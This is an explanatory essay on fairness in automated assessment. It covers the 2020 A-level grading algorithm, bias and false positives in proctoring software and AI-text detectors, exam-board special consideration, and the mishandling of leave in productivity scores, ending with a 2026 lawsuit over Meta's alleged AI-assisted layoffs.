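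Ofqual knew about this problem and had been relying on appeals to correct it. In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem of bright students at historically low-attaining schools affected about 0.2% of grades, and said it could not determine in advance which of those grades should change. If the 0.2% applies to A-levels alone, it comes to about 1,400 grades. Ofqual was probably right that no formula could correct them. But choosing which grades a person should review is easier than deciding which to change, and it would have been possible to review 1,400.

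### Small classes and the withdrawal

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, where one strong student can greatly change the percentages, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for those classes. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, describes the rule as it became public on 7 August, six days before results. Students in groups of up to five got their teachers' grades, those in groups of more than 15 got the model's grades, and those in between got a mixture of the two.

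In the full rule, "size" was the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the school's past entries, an average that stays close to the smaller number. A class of 8 at a school with 24 past students counted as 12. Because 12 is seven-tenths of the way from 5 to 15, the model's prediction got 70% of the weight and the teachers' grades got 30%. If the teachers had given 50% of the class an A or better and the model predicted 20%, the school's target was 29%.

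This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades were generous, so students in small classes did better. In music, where 69% of schools and colleges had small groups, the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points on the previous year. In psychology, where only 8% had small groups, the share rose by 0.5 points. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual told MPs that it had known about this and had found no solution. It also argued that private schools would have gained more if all students had received their teachers' grades.

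Students got their results on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7% matched the teachers' grades, 2.2% were higher and 39.1%, or about 281,000, were lower. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more.

Many of the teachers' grades behind the 39.1% were too high, so the figure is not an error rate. Nobody can say how many were too high, because nobody sat the exams. When Ofqual tried the model on 2019 data, leaving out the smallest groups, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But Ofqual assumed for this test that schools had ranked their students correctly, and an error of one grade can still make a student miss a university offer.

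The model's grades stood for four days. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* records that on 17 August the regulator told exam boards to reissue every A-level grade, using the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had built similar models, also went back to teachers' grades.

Ofqual told MPs that the model had worked exactly as intended and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Students would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a prediction when they had never had the chance to sit the exam. They could in theory take one in the autumn, but for many that was too late to keep their university place.

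Much of this is right, but the process deserves more blame. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the exam regulators had checked results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before release. The office called public concern about large gaps between teachers' grades and final grades predictable. Ofqual had predicted some of it. According to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, it briefed the prime minister's office on 7 August 2020 about the risk to outlying students.

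In its aggregate checks, Ofqual found that gaps between richer and poorer students had not widened, and Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar levels of adjustment across socio-economic groups. But a model can be fair to every group on average and still give the wrong grade to an individual student, such as the girl at the top of that class of 30.

### Flags for cheating

An accusation of cheating is a claim about what caused odd behaviour or text, so a flag is useful only if the cause was dishonesty. A grade, by contrast, describes a student's work whatever the reason for its faults.

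Remote proctoring software monitors students through their webcams while they take exams at home. It typically flags a missing face, a second person, voices, or eyes that keep leaving the screen, and ranks the recordings by how suspicious they seem. A student may look away because she is reading notes, has a tic, or sees her little brother come in. In 2020, Lydia X. Z. Brown of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, explained how the software can flag disabled students as suspicious, including those who need frequent toilet breaks or use a screen reader. Brown's argument is strong, though it is based on how the software works and doesn't measure how often this happens.

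In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) analysed automated proctoring results for 357 students on four university courses. The software was significantly more likely to flag students with darker skin for review, and it flagged women with the darkest skin most often. These differences don't establish false-positive rates, which would require knowing who cheated.

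*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans et al., 2021) tested the software on 30 student volunteers, six of whom cheated as instructed. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that schools could put up with false alarms and still catch few cheaters.

Proctoring companies usually reply that their software only flags sessions and that the school decides what to do. But in 2021 one of them, ProctorU, stopped selling proctoring by AI alone and said that schools were reviewing only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. These findings are several years old and face detection has improved, so the numbers may not hold for products on sale now. Better detection will find dark-skinned faces in dim rooms more reliably, but it still can't determine why a student looked away.

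Activity logs can also be misread without context. In 2021 Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of cheating because logs showed their devices opening course material during exams. The learning platform could generate such entries by itself when a student had left a phone or tablet logged in. The school eventually dropped all the cases.

Early AI-text detectors were unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it within six months. That year Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they flagged few essays by American eighth-graders.

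The likely reason is that many of these detectors measured how predictable each word was, and both language models and people with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to an average of 12%, so students could lower their risk of being falsely accused of using AI by having it revise their essays.

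Turnitin, whose detector is built into software that many universities already had, was not among the seven. Later in 2023 it reported results from its own test, with false-positive rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words. The gap was wider on shorter texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent study, tested three newer commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI-written counterparts. One commercial tool, Pangram, kept its false positives at or below 0.5% while catching most AI text, whereas the open-source detector misclassified a large share of the human passages. The 61% figure therefore no longer applies to the best tools, but the study doesn't settle how they treat a second-language student's coursework, because its passages were things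 like news articles, reviews and résumés.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a school checks thousands of papers. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 after working out that a 1% error rate on the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before would have meant about 750 false accusations. The share of flags that are false depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 900 of those and 90 honest ones, so one flag in eleven is false. If only 200 are AI-written, it flags 180 of those and 98 honest ones, so more than a third of the flags are false. The errors are probably also concentrated among students whose natural style sets off the detector. Such a student may be accused repeatedly, and a teacher may take the second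 flag as confirmation of the first.

Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether a student had cheated. A dyslexic student may have permission to use an AI tool to tidy her sentences, while a classmate may have had the same tool write the whole essay. The detector could correctly identify both texts as largely AI-generated, even though only the classmate cheated.

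## Deciding which circumstances should affect a result

Even if a school knew every relevant fact about its students, such as who had permission to use an AI tool, whose laptop froze, and who sat the exam with a fever, it would still have to decide which of these facts should change a result, and by how much. Anyone building an assessment system faces the same decision and should make it before collecting the facts, since there is little point in asking people about their health if the answer can't affect the result.

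### Three uses of a result

The same number can be used to record what someone produced, to judge their ability or effort, and to decide on their pay, dismissal or admission. A circumstance may matter for one use but not another.

A student sits a 100-mark A-level paper with a fever and gets 61. She got 70, 72 and 74 on three practice papers. In this simplified example, this one paper decides her grade, a B starts at 62, and her university place depends on getting a B.

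The recorded mark should stay at 61. The examiner marked what was on the page, and the fever doesn't make any more of those answers correct. The exam board also needs the real mark, for instance to check whether the examiner was too strict.

Her exam score of 61 probably understates how much she knows. A teacher writing her a reference can say so without inventing a better number. He can give more weight to the practice papers, or say that the exam is weak evidence because she was ill.

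The university can't decide what to do from her knowledge of the subject alone. It could take her with a 61, ask her to resit, or give the place to someone who met the offer. The choice depends partly on how many places it has left and what it promised other applicants.

Workplace software often keeps one number for all three uses. The support engineer who closed 84 tickets in the 18 weeks she worked would have closed about 121 over the full 26 weeks at the same pace. If the software replaces 84 with 121, whoever plans help desk staffing will count on work that nobody did. If it keeps only 84, her manager may mark her down for being on leave. A system that stores the count, the weekly rate and the rating separately avoids both mistakes.

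### What the result is for

Suppose an electrician with flu fails a practical wiring test. An employer who wants to know how good he will be next year has reason to distrust the result. But if the test leads to a licence, his future customers will rely on that licence as evidence that he can wire a house safely, and having flu is no evidence of that. He should get another test, but no extra marks on this one. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), through which the UK's main exam boards agree common rules, takes a similar position. Its *A guide to the special consideration process* warns that boards may be unable to make allowances where a qualification confers a licence to practise or requires a demonstration of practical competence.

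It also matters whether a circumstance stopped someone from showing what they could do or from learning to do it. A fever on the day of a chemistry exam hides what a student knows, while a term without a chemistry teacher may mean she never learned it. JCQ allows for the fever but not for the missing teacher, on the grounds that adjusting for missed teaching would make grades misstate what students had attained.

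A grade meant to measure how much chemistry a student knows should not be adjusted because she had no teacher, even though that is harsh on her. But a university wants to predict how she will do after three years of decent teaching, and for that purpose the missing teacher is highly relevant. A designer therefore needs to know how a result will be used before deciding whether lost teaching should affect it.

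The same problem comes up at work. If an employer never trained a new hire on the ticketing system, her slow pace accurately reflects what she can do now. But it would be a bad reason to dismiss her, and it is weak evidence of how she would do with training.

### How exam boards separate marking from adjustment

An adjustment is a change to a score, or to a decision based on it, to account for a person's circumstances. For GCSEs and A-levels, examiners mark the script without considering the student's health, and any adjustment comes from a separate process called special consideration.

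The student or her parents first discuss the matter with the school. The school decides whether the case meets JCQ's published criteria, a senior member of staff authorises the evidence, and the school applies to the exam board online. The board then adds a percentage of the paper's total marks. Boards ask for evidence in a sample of cases, but the online system decides most applications instantly. Software can make these decisions with little controversy because people who know the student have already established the facts and JCQ has fixed the amounts.

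| Allowance | Examples from JCQ's scale |
|---|---|
| 5% | Death of an immediate family member within three months of the exam; terminal illness |
| 4% | Major surgery at or near the time of the exam; death of a member of the extended family within the past month |
| 3% | Broken limb; flare-up of a long-term condition such as Crohn's disease |
| 2% | Illness at the time of the exam; concussion |
| 1% | Hay fever on the day; ongoing noise during the exam |

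The student with a fever would normally get 2%, or two marks, which takes her from 61 to 63 and gives her a B. If she had also suffered a recent bereavement, the school could apply for an allowance only on the more serious ground, because it can't combine allowances.

Even the maximum would take her only to 66, short of her practice average of 72. The boards aren't trying to estimate what she would have got. JCQ says that larger adjustments would jeopardise the standard of the qualification, and accepts that some students should therefore not enter for the exam. A small fixed allowance is easy to defend against complaints that it is too generous, but it does little for someone whose circumstances were severe. The student who lost about 12 of 35 marks when her laptop froze would get back at most 1.75 under JCQ's cap, so she needs the lost time back or another exam.

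UK universities mostly rely on that second kind of remedy. Under their mitigating-circumstances procedures, a student sends a claim and evidence to a panel or an administrator, and the work is marked as usual. Rules vary a lot between universities, but the usual outcomes are an extension, a waived late penalty or a new attempt that counts as the first. Many universities avoid changing the mark itself. Many also have a "fit to sit" rule, which treats a student who turns up for an exam as having declared herself well enough to take it. A strict version of that rule would leave the student with a fever worse off for taking the exam than for staying at home.

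Unlike adding two marks, letting a student try again produces evidence about what they know. New attempts used to be expensive because someone had to mark another script. If a language model does the marking, most of the remaining cost is in writing a second paper, so an institution that automates its grading has less excuse for refusing a new attempt.

Separating the two steps also prevents double counting. Suppose a school puts the student's medical note into the grading model's prompt, and the model becomes more lenient and gives her 64, three marks more than it would have without the note. The exams office, unaware of this, adds its two marks and reports 66. She has now received a five-mark allowance that nobody chose and that is hard to detect. It's safer to keep the note out of the prompt and add the allowance afterwards with a fixed rule.

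### Why telling the decision-maker is not enough

Experiments by the psychologist Don Moore and his colleagues suggest that people make too little allowance for circumstances. If an AI system leaves a score unchanged and only attaches a note about the circumstances, the person making the decision may therefore not adjust for them enough.

Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, asked 23 admissions staff at a selective US university to choose four of nine fictional applicants to an MBA programme. The applicants came from colleges that the instructions described as similar in quality and selectivity, but the average grade was 2.4 at some colleges, 3.0 at others and 3.6 at the most lenient. At each kind of college, one applicant was 0.3 below the average, one was on it and one was 0.3 above. The staff saw both figures, and a sentence that stated the difference between them.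 They admitted the following shares:

| Average grade at the college | Applicant 0.3 below average | Applicant at average | Applicant 0.3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 | 30% | 91% | 96% |

If staff had fully adjusted for how strictly each college graded, they would have admitted all three applicants with above-average grades for their college and one of those with average grades. Instead, they admitted the above-average applicant from the strictest college slightly less often than the below-average applicant from the most lenient one (26% against 30%).

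The staff did make some allowance for the college's average grade, but it was too small. Two of the nine applicants had grades of about 3.3. The one whose college averaged 3.0 got in 87% of the time, and the one whose college averaged 3.6 got in 30% of the time.

In a second experiment, 129 executives rated airport managers for promotion based on the share of flights that left on time. Half the airports had historical on-time rates of about 85%, and the others about 70%. Managers at the easier airports got ratings about half a point higher on a seven-point scale for the same performance relative to their airport's history. A manager's own performance had a much larger effect, with ratings rising about two and a half points between five percentage points below the historical rate and five above it. At that rate, executives who took the raw percentages at face value would have given managers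 at the easier airports an advantage of nearly four points, so the half-point gap means they corrected for most of the difference between airports.

Swift and colleagues ran a third experiment, in which the leniency was random and participants knew it, to address the objections that strict colleges may be worse in some way or that improving on 85% may be harder than improving on 70%. Contestants had guessed people's weights. For some, a guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds of the truth, and for others only if it was within 4 pounds. Participants earned lottery tickets for picking contestants who would do well in the next round, and 82% of them picked more contestants from the lenient group than from the strict one. The mistake made little difference to their results, since their picks averaged 3.56 correct answers out of ten and the three most accurate contestants averaged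 3.67.

Swift and colleagues found a similar pattern in real applications to four selective US business schools. Among applicants with the same standing relative to their college's average grade, those from colleges where the average was 0.17 points higher had 31% higher odds of moving up from rejection to the waiting list, or from the waiting list to a place. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the schools may not have had the averages, and a high average may partly reflect good students. The estimate also lost statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

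Gino, Moore and colleagues had already reported in *Correspondence Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2007; journal version 2010) that evaluators favoured people who did well because of lenient grading or an easy task. Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, denies accusations of data fraud in other work. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who handled the data, Moore says that Gino did not collect the data for any study in either paper. The other two co-authors gave no individual answers.

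Correspondence bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to explain results by the person and underrate the situation. Researchers dispute how general it is. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, question whether it is a bias at all, and *Ability or luck*, a systematic review, found only partial support for the view that people systematically mistake luck or background for ability. In older experiments, participants often couldn't tell how much the situation mattered, so giving it little weight could have been reasonable. That justification is weaker for Moore's experiments, where participants were given the figures.

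More explanation may not help. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* (Sharek, Swift and Moore, 2013) found that the error persisted even when a simple subtraction would have avoided it, and that a wide range of attempts to train or prompt people out of it failed. In *The psychological phenomenon that skews college admissions and hiring*, Swift told Quartz that the bias went away only when evaluators saw the relative figure alone.

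The support engineer's manager should see "4.7 tickets per week worked, against a goal of 4.6" rather than "84 of 120 tickets; note: on leave for eight weeks", because the weekly rate already accounts for her leave. The original count can stay in the system for anyone who needs to check the calculation.

### Contextual admissions

Context changes decisions, even if people don't use it fully. The education researcher Michael Bastedo tested this in a 2017 experiment with 311 admissions officers at selective US colleges. Officers who received detailed information about applicants' high schools were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to recommend admitting a disadvantaged applicant from an underserved school, according to the University of Michigan's *Holistic Admissions Practices* (2022). The comparison group already had a fair amount of information about the applicant's family and school,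 so the increase came from better detail.

In *Contextualizing the SAT* (2022), Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues then had 321 officers review four invented applications, two from disadvantaged students and two from better-off ones. They also showed a random half of the officers the median SAT scores for each applicant's school and neighbourhood. In the version for the most selective colleges, one disadvantaged applicant scored 670 in reading at a school where the median was 430, and a better-off applicant scored 720 at a school where the median was 600.

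Officers who saw the medians were more likely to accept both kinds of applicant. Bastedo and colleagues had expected only the disadvantaged applicants to gain, but the better-off student was also well above her classmates, so the result makes sense. It also limits what the experiment can show about real admissions, because officers could accept as many applicants as they liked, whereas a real college has a fixed number of places. If context makes all applicants look better, it may not change their ranking.

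In a third, more realistic set of experiments, officers at eight universities re-read real applications from earlier years. At universities that said they considered the whole application, officers who saw a dashboard of contextual data were more likely to recommend disadvantaged applicants. But even without the dashboard, officers were more generous to students from very disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods than the original decisions had been. Taking part in a study with no places at stake apparently changed how they judged.

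These adjusted judgements may or may not be more accurate. Bastedo and others, using records of 2.3 million students in a Midwestern state, found that grades and test scores measured relative to a student's high school were strongly associated with success at college. This supports using the relative measures, but it doesn't prove that they predict better than raw grades, which also predict college success well. Anyone designing an adjustment for a prediction should check on past cases whether the adjusted or the original score was closer to what happened.

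### Comparability and excuses

The most serious objection to adjusting results is that it makes them incomparable. If one student's 63 includes two marks added for a fever and another's doesn't, the two scores no longer represent the same amount of correct work.

That is true of the record, and it is a good reason not to change the record. But the unadjusted marks weren't comparable as evidence of ability either, because a 61 with a fever and a 61 in good health suggest different levels of knowledge. A fixed scale helps by giving the same allowance for the same kind of problem at every school. The scale is crude, though, because a mild illness and a much worse one may both get 2%.

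Other critics worry that adjustment rewards excuses. JCQ's rules exclude many of the obvious ones, such as misreading the timetable, going to a wedding, drinking or moving house, and schools must have evidence. Even so, Ofqual's *Special consideration in GCSE, AS and A level* reports 725,115 requests in England in summer 2025, of which exam boards approved 96.1%. About one student in eight (12.2%) had at least one request approved.

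A 96% approval rate could mean that the boards approve requests with little scrutiny, or that schools screen out weak cases first, as JCQ requires. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, so an auditor would need to look at a sample of the evidence. The small allowances limit the harm in either case, but two undeserved marks could still move a student over a grade boundary and give her a university place that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

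The usual reply to both objections is to confine the adjustment to the decision. The mark stays at 61, and the university takes the fever into account when it decides whether to admit her. The mark then still records how she performed in the exam, but this approach has two drawbacks. Every university she applies to must learn about her illness, whereas under special consideration only her school and the exam boards need to know. Admissions staff may also make too little allowance for the illness, as they did for applicants' circumstances in Swift and colleagues' experiment. Confining the adjustment to the decision therefore works best when the adjustment follows a fixed rule and the decision-maker sees the adjusted figure without the medical details.

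How strict an assessor is about excuses should depend on who a mistake would harm. If a warehouse believes a picker's false story about a stopped conveyor, it fails to issue one warning. If a university believes a false story about an illness, another applicant may lose a place. It makes sense to ask for more proof in the second case, though getting it without prying is a separate problem.

### A table for designers

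An organisation can write these choices down before its system scores anyone. The last column matters because different people should set the rule and confirm the facts, and neither should be the manager or teacher judging the person. For example, JCQ sets the criteria, while the school confirms that the student was ill. The entries below are suggestions that another organisation could reasonably change, although an employer may have no choice where the law protects leave.

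| Circumstance | Record of what the person produced | Judgement of ability or effort | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever during an exam | Keep the mark | Treat the mark as weak evidence | Fixed allowance or new attempt | Exam board sets the rule; school confirms the illness |
| Laptop froze for part of an exam | Keep the mark for the unfinished script | Ignore the part the student couldn't attempt | Extra time or new exam | Exams office sets the rule; invigilator confirms the fault |
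| A term without a teacher | Keep the mark | Counts for potential, not for current knowledge | May count for admission, not for the qualification | University sets the rule; school confirms the dates |
| Flu during a licensing test | Keep the result | Treat a failure as weak evidence | No allowance; offer another test | Licensing body sets the rule; test centre confirms |
| Eight weeks of approved leave | Keep 84 tickets | Use tickets per week worked | No lower rating because of the leave | HR sets the rule; leave records confirm the dates |
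| Conveyor stopped for an hour | Keep 800 items | Leave the hour out of the rate | No warning for the lost hour | Site management sets the rule; fault log confirms |
| Misread the exam timetable | Record the absence | Says nothing about knowledge of the subject | No allowance | Exam board sets the rule; school confirms |
| A circumstance nobody listed | Keep the result | Leave the judgement open | No penalty until someone has looked at it | A named person outside the line of management |

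## Handling absences and gaps in a work record

An employer can only compare people by tickets per week worked if the record shows which weeks they worked, and many systems store only the output. An employee on leave closes no tickets, so the program finds no data for that week and treats it as a week in which she worked but achieved nothing. Counting missing data as zero output is probably the most common error in software that assesses work.

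Suppose an employee closes 5, 4 and 6 tickets in three weeks and is off sick for the fourth. Her average is 5 if the program skips the fourth week and 3.75 if it enters a zero. Programmers often replace blanks with zeros early on, because blanks can make later calculations fail, and a manager who sees only the 3.75 cannot tell that it includes a zero for a week of sick leave.

The opposite error is to excuse every blank. If someone closed no tickets for a week and the HR system shows no leave, she may have been idle, ill without reporting it, or busy with work the ticket system doesn't count. The program should record that week as unknown until somebody finds out what happened.

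### Why the data is missing

Statisticians sort gaps in data into three categories by their cause, using a scheme that grew out of Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*.

Data is missing completely at random when the cause is unrelated to the people or the work. If a server fault wipes one Tuesday's scans for a whole warehouse, every picker's average over the remaining days is still a fair estimate.

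Statisticians use the confusing name "missing at random" for data whose gaps depend only on things the record shows. Suppose the night shift has older scanners that miss one item in ten, no matter who uses them. Night pickers will look 10% slower than day pickers. But the record shows who worked nights, so an analyst can remove the error by comparing night pickers with each other.

Data is missing not at random when its absence is related to the missing value itself. Gaps caused by illness are usually of this kind. The missing value is what the employee would have produced if she had come to work, and she stayed home because she was too ill to produce much.

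For example, a support engineer might normally close 5 tickets a week, but only 2 with a bad flu. Over 24 weeks, she works 20, closes 100 tickets, and is off sick with flu for the other four. Skipping the sick weeks gives an average of 5.0 tickets a week, and counting them as zeros gives 4.2. If she had worked through the flu, she would have averaged 4.5. No formula could get that number from her tickets alone, because the record contains no weeks in which she worked with flu.

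For a performance review, 5.0 is still the right figure if the employer has decided that illness shouldn't count against people. The weeks on either side of the leave are harder to handle. Suppose she was ill for three weeks before she saw a doctor, and closed 2 tickets in each. Her record then shows 91 tickets in 20 weeks, or 4.55 a week, which is 9% below her normal pace even though the program has correctly left out all her sick leave.

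Work data from periods of leave for other reasons are often missing not at random too. Some people put off leave until a project ends, so they are away in weeks that would have been quiet, while others take leave because the workload has become unbearable. The link is weaker for parental leave, since the date of a birth has little to do with how work is going, but tiredness and medical appointments can still affect work in the weeks around it.

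Nobody can tell from a work record alone whether its data is missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. Standard methods for filling gaps with estimates mostly assume that it is. A vendor's assurance that its software "handles missing data" therefore means little unless the vendor explains what the software assumes about people on leave.

### Totals and rates

The usual repair is to divide output by exposure, the time a person had to produce it. In this example, the typical member of a team completed 56 tasks last year, and one employee took 12 weeks of leave:

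| | Typical peer | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56 | 45 |
| Weeks worked | 48 | 36 |
| Tasks per week | 1.17 | 1.25 |

She took 12 weeks of leave and finished 11 fewer tasks than her peers, which put her total at 80% of theirs. In many companies, that would be enough to start a conversation about underperformance. But someone working at her peers' pace would have finished 14 fewer tasks after the same leave, and in the weeks she worked, her rate was 7% higher than theirs.

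### Where the weekly rate misleads

Tasks finished per week worked is a much better measure than total tasks finished, but it assumes that every week at work offers the same chance to finish tasks, and taking leave tends to make that assumption false.

If she spent her last two weeks before leave writing notes and briefing a colleague, she had only 34 weeks for her own tasks, and her rate was 1.32. She may also have handed over four tasks that were three-quarters done. When the colleague closes them, the software credits him with all four, although she did three tasks' worth of the work. An employer can reduce these errors by logging handover work separately and leaving transferred tasks out of both people's counts.

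The return is often slow as well. Someone who comes back at half-time for four weeks has done two weeks' worth of work, so it is better to count hours than calendar weeks. Counting hours doesn't correct for delayed results, though. Suppose a sale takes about 12 weeks from first call to signature, and a saleswoman takes 12 weeks of leave. The deals she opened before she left close while she is away, and for her first 12 weeks back she has nothing ready to sign. If software excludes only her leave, it ignores the deals that closed while she was away and still counts the 12 weeks when she had none to close. In a job like that, the employer should either shift the excluded period by 12 weeks or count something that happens sooner, such as first meetings.

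Seasonal work can reverse the verdict. Suppose the typical peer's 56 tasks came from 16 busy weeks at 2 tasks a week and 32 quiet weeks at 0.75. What the employee's 45 tasks mean then depends on when she was away:

| When she took her 12 weeks | What a typical peer completed in the 36 weeks she worked | Her 45 tasks by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Busy season | 32 | 41% more |
| Quiet season | 47 | 4% fewer |

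Her weekly rate is 1.25 in both cases. The fair comparison is with the total her peers completed in the weeks she worked, which is easy to calculate if several people do similar jobs. Differences in equipment or task difficulty require a fuller statistical adjustment.

Short records have another problem, which is luck. Suppose a new hire completes 5 tasks in her first 4 weeks. Her rate is also 1.25, but it is much less informative. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate the person would show over a very long period. If tasks finish independently and at a steady average pace, it is roughly the square root of the count divided by the time:

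- 5 tasks in 4 weeks: √5 ÷ 4 = 0.56
- 45 tasks in 36 weeks: √45 ÷ 36 = 0.19

The new hire's true pace could easily be half her peers' or nearly double it. Even the employee with 36 weeks is less than half a standard error above her peers, so her record doesn't show that she is faster than they are. But it does make the 80% figure hard to believe, because someone whose true pace was 80% of the peers' would complete 45 or more tasks in 36 weeks less than 5% of the time.

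Luck on this scale makes rankings unreliable. If 60 people all work at exactly the typical pace of 1.17 and each has a four-week record, about nine will have completed two tasks or fewer, which looks like less than half the typical pace, and about six will have completed eight or more. A ranking that mixes short and long records will therefore tend to put new hires and people just back from leave at the top and the bottom. Real tasks also vary in size and often arrive in batches, which usually makes the noise worse than the formula suggests.

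### Rules for interrupted and short records

An employer should first set the system to add nothing to a person's output, time worked, targets, streaks or trends during leave or a recorded equipment fault. If a rolling score covers the past 12 weeks, someone returning from 12 weeks of leave will have a score of zero unless the system uses the last 12 weeks she worked. Sick notes can arrive late, so the system also has to recalculate old scores when the leave record changes.

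Pausing the clock fixes the average but not the noise, so the employer also needs a minimum exposure, below which the system gives no score. The formula for the standard error provides a way to set it. As a share of the rate, the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so 16 tasks give 25% and 100 tasks give 10%. The time needed depends on how quickly tasks come in:

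| Standard error as a share of the rate | Tasks needed | Weeks at 1.17 tasks a week | Weeks at 4.6 tickets a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| 20% | 25 | 22 | 6 |
| 15% | 45 | 39 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 86 | 22 |

A 20% gap between two people's true rates is reasonably clear only once the standard error is around 10%. At the 1.17 tasks a week in the last row, that takes 86 weeks, so an annual ranking of this team would mostly reflect luck even if nobody took leave. The support engineers could be compared after about half a year. A warehouse picker who handles 200 items an hour reaches 100 items in 30 minutes, but the formula doesn't work there because a single stopped conveyor affects the rate far more than random variation does. A minimum of several full shifts would make more sense.

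Which row to use depends on what the score is for. A standard error of 25% may be good enough for a private note suggesting that someone ask for help, but it is far too large for a decision about dismissal.

When a person's record is below the minimum, the system should withhold the rank as well as the score. Some programs sort blank entries to the bottom of a list, which makes the person appear to rank last, as the rule was meant to prevent. Filling in the team average is kinder, but the result is made up. The minimum should also apply to everyone with a short record, including new hires and people who have changed teams, so that a missing rank doesn't reveal who has been on leave.

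Declining to rank someone can harm her if promotion requires a rank, and some decisions can't wait for more data. In a layoff, an employer may have only 4 weeks of this year's work from someone who was on leave. It can use her work from the year before the leave, provided it also looks at earlier years for the people it compares her with.

### The Meta lawsuit

Twenty-six Meta employees selected for a mass layoff sued the company anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July 2026, alleging that it had counted leave as poor performance. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and had notified the affected employees in May. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that all 26 had taken legally protected leave and had asked for or received an accommodation for a disability.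 About half had taken leave for pregnancy or caring duties, including four men who took parental leave.

The complaint alleges that Meta used a "constellation" of AI systems to help choose whom to lay off. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists them: an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, productivity scores based on data such as keystrokes and browser history, AI-assisted review tools, and dashboards that counted each employee's use of AI. According to the complaint, employees on leave could not accumulate many of these scores. It also alleges that Meta "did not neutralise those inputs for protected leave" (quoted in Human Resources Director, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*) and did not pause the system to review people individually.

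If that is true, Meta made the basic error of treating missing data as zero output. One man also alleges that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. That would instead be deliberate retaliation, which correcting the calculation wouldn't prevent.

The 26 cases also do not show that Meta disproportionately selected people who had taken leave. If one in ten employees had recently taken leave, a company that cut 8,000 of about 80,000 jobs without considering leave would still lay off about 800 people who had taken it. Proof would require comparing the share of leave-takers whom Meta selected with the share of other employees it selected, ideally within the same teams and job levels.

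Meta denies the claims. It told the court that business leaders had made the decisions using documented, neutral criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, location and specialised skills.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. He found that the employees had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which Sellers explains is a lower bar than showing they were likely to win. The employees couldn't establish how Meta had made its choices because, the judge said, they "were not in the rooms where it happened". Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'* that the judge also said the parties would have to exchange evidence in arbitration, a private alternative to court, to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

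The main obstacle was having to show irreparable harm. The judge held that arbitration could later make up for lost pay, health insurance and shares. He was more concerned about four employees on work visas sponsored by Meta, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He wrote that their situation would "likely constitute irreparable harm" (quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*) and ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them.

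Meta answered on 23 July with a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a director in its HR department. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes it in detail. Doan stated that AI had not chosen whom to lay off, helped anyone choose, or calculated performance scores. She said that Meta launched the activity-monitoring tool named in the complaint only on 22 April, when the selection was well under way, and that the people choosing could not see its data. She also said that they could not see who had been on leave and that they assessed everyone "uniformly".

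The denial about AI, if accurate, answers a large part of the complaint. The point about leave is weaker than it sounds. Hiding leave from decision-makers protects people from a manager who resents it, but if the ratings already counted leave as low output, hiding it also removes the last chance to notice the error. Whether it helped or hurt depends on how Meta produced the ratings. CXM points out that the declaration doesn't address whether employees' use of AI tools fed into them, and the complaint alleges that the dashboards of AI use kept running while people were away. The ratings could therefore have penalized leave even if a person made every decision.

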